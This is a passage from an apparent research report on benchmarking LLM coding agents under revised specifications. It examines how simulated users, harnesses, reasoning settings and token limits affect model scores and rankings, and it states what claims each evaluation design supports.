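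Raghavendra and colleagues also tested how much the simulated user matters. Their main user is modelled on a common type of real developer, who sends short messages and criticises details one at a time. They compared it with a neutral user, who gives the requirements more readily, and had two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, play the main user.

| Agent model | Neutral user | Critical user, played by Opus 4.7 | Critical user, played by GPT 5.5 |
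|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |

The critical user lowered success for four of the five models and increased the number of steps those four took by 28% to 49%. Sonnet did better with the neutral user than when it had the full specification at the start.

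Changing the model that played the user reversed the order of the top two agents. GPT 5.5 led by 2.7 points when Opus 4.7 played the user, and Opus 4.8 led by 6.7 points when GPT 5.5 did. With only 75 trials in each cell, chance could explain the reversal. The change had a clearer effect on the amount of work. GPT 5.5's average step count rose from 340 to 510, and the average number of commands the user ran to inspect its work rose from 24 to 120.

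A user who reacts to each agent is more realistic than a fixed script, but the agents then don't all face the same revisions. Kimi usually stopped after the first correction. When Opus 4.7 played the user, Kimi exchanged about three messages with it per trial, compared with six to eight for the other models. Kimi's low score therefore partly reflects stopping early, which is a real weakness, but it is little evidence of how Kimi would have handled the remaining requirements. A model also assigned causes to the failures of all five agents, and about 12% of those causes were requirements that the user had never stated, which are faults in the test.

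An evaluator could separate these effects by also running a scripted version in which every agent receives the same messages. If an agent tries to submit early, the harness can deliver the next message, as DynaRev's harness does.

### What a "model" score includes

Most published comparisons test a model together with a harness and its settings. In SWE-Shift, the four systems with the highest success on unchanged copies are the only four that ran in their developers' own applications, the Codex app for GPT and the Claude Code app for Claude. Huang and colleagues ran the other 13 on their own servers and limited each response to 4,096 tokens. These differences may explain some of the gap between the two groups. The researchers also built and checked the first 24 scenarios with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex app, which could make those scenarios easier or harder for that system than for others.

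SWE-INTERACT likewise uses Codex for GPT, Claude Code for Claude, Kimi's own tool for Kimi, and the independent harness OpenCode for Gemini. This design is reasonable for comparing products that developers might buy, but it can't show how the results would change if each model ran in another's harness.

**Reasoning effort.** Huang and colleagues set both GPT and Claude to "xhigh", but the same label may not mean the same amount of computation. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which tested models from 2025, found that its software translated "high" into 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI didn't disclose what its settings meant. In 21 of the leaderboard's 36 comparisons, the higher effort setting gave equal or lower accuracy.

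SWE-INTERACT's token counts exclude tokens read from a cache. Kimi used 5.37 million tokens per interactive trial by this measure and GPT 5.5 used 0.36 million, although Kimi took only a third as many steps. The gap is more likely due to differences in caching than to a fifteenfold difference in work.

The same limit can affect models differently. SWE-Shift's token limit includes input, so an agent that rereads a long history reaches it sooner. In a test of five systems, each doubling of the limit, up to four times the usual one million tokens, raised paired success by 0.79 to 2.67 points. Gains of that size are larger than the gaps between many neighbouring systems in the main table. Further increases in the limit made little difference.

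How the harness handles a change can matter even more. On the same five systems, Huang and colleagues added a notice of the change, then an update on the current state, and finally removed the dialogue from before the change. Together, these three steps raised paired success by 5.98 to 8.71 points. One system reached 17.54%, above the 16.88% that Claude Fable 5.1 scored without them.

Even an identical configuration can give different results. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 15 tasks with the same harness and with random sampling turned off. The model's score rose from 11 tasks (73.3%) to 13 (86.7%).

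### Separating the model from the harness

A change of harness can alter models' scores a great deal without changing the gap between them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites leaderboard results for two harnesses, one designed for software repair and one for general use. Switching to the general one lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%, but Claude's lead stayed at 22 points.

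The comparison becomes unreliable when a harness suits some models better than others. On a set of web tasks in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude models did better with the harness Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. Using only one of these harnesses would have favoured one developer's models. Before this project, researchers had tested four or more of its models with the same harness on only two of its nine benchmarks.

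Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, provide more recent evidence. They ran ten models with seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, such as updating records and preparing reports. They calculate the interaction for each pair of model and harness as:

interaction = score of the pair − model's average − harness's average + overall average

For Kimi-K3 with Claude Code, this gives 60.0 − 66.0 − 65.9 + 65.0, or about −7 points (this report's calculation from the printed scores), so the pair scored about that much lower than the averages for Kimi-K3 and Claude Code would predict. Kimi-K3 ranked ninth of the ten models with Claude Code but tied for third with OpenCode.

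Changing the harness moved the scores of nine of the models by 5.0 to 9.5 points and that of Qwen3.8-27B by 39.2. The averages of the eight strongest models span only 4.9 points (this report's calculation), so their ranking is uncertain. It is less so for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came first with six of the seven harnesses.

Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so their interaction figures include some chance variation. *MedicalHarness* (2026) ran every model-harness pair several times, and its decomposition reports the variation between runs separately.

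Other evidence suggests that the model matters much more than the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. But the models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and models that differ so much in capability will naturally show large effects. The harness is more likely to affect the ranking when the models are similar, which is also when people most need a benchmark to choose between them.

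Rankings of models with similar scores can change in narrower tasks too. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models' compliance with banking rules and found that Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant when the harness included a reviewer and the least compliant when the agent had to search for the rules. Neighbouring models' intervals overlapped, so the paper treats the rank changes as a warning about single-harness tests.

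None of these harness experiments changes the task partway through. The evidence that harnesses matter when a task is revised comes from SWE-Shift, which tested notices, updates and removed dialogue but didn't test each model in several complete harnesses.

### What each design justifies saying

The appropriate wording depends on what the evaluator varied and what stayed the same.

| Design | Wording it can support |
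|---|---|
| One run per task, with a different harness for each model | This system scored higher on these tasks |
| The same, with enough varied tasks and repeated runs | This system does better on tasks of this kind |
| Matched runs with and without the revision | The revision lowered this system's success by this much |
| Several models with the same harness, limits and messages | This model does better with this harness |
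| Every model with several harnesses, with repeated runs | This model does better across these harnesses |
| Several models from each family, across harnesses and benchmarks | This model family does better |

The wording in each row is also justified only if an interval supports the difference. SWE-Shift can support the claim that GPT-6 Astra, running in the Codex app at its chosen reasoning setting, had the highest observed success after these changes, but not the broader claim that GPT models adapt better than Kimi models.

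Large differences within families make such claims hard to support. In SWE-Shift, retention ranges from 6.02% to 30.45% among the three Qwen systems, which is most of the range across all 17 systems. The two Kimi models differ by 9.5 points, but the family averages differ by only 3.8 points across the five families with two models each. A model's family is therefore a poor predictor of how much success a new model will retain.

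To test a claim about a model family, an evaluator would need models of several sizes and generations from each developer. Every model would need to run with the same set of harnesses, including those from rival developers, and on several benchmarks that revise the specification in different ways. The sample size should be the number of models rather than the number of runs, because running one Claude model a thousand more times provides no information about how other Claude models differ from it.

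Comparing families may require an impractical number of models. If the spread within the five two-model families is typical, an evaluator would need about 9 models per family for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in retention between two families. Including Qwen's wider spread raises this to about 34. These estimates are this report's own, and the observed spread includes some measurement error. Developers release few models in each generation, so an evaluator would have to include older ones, and the result might not apply to the next release. Naming the exact models, harnesses and settings is more realistic.
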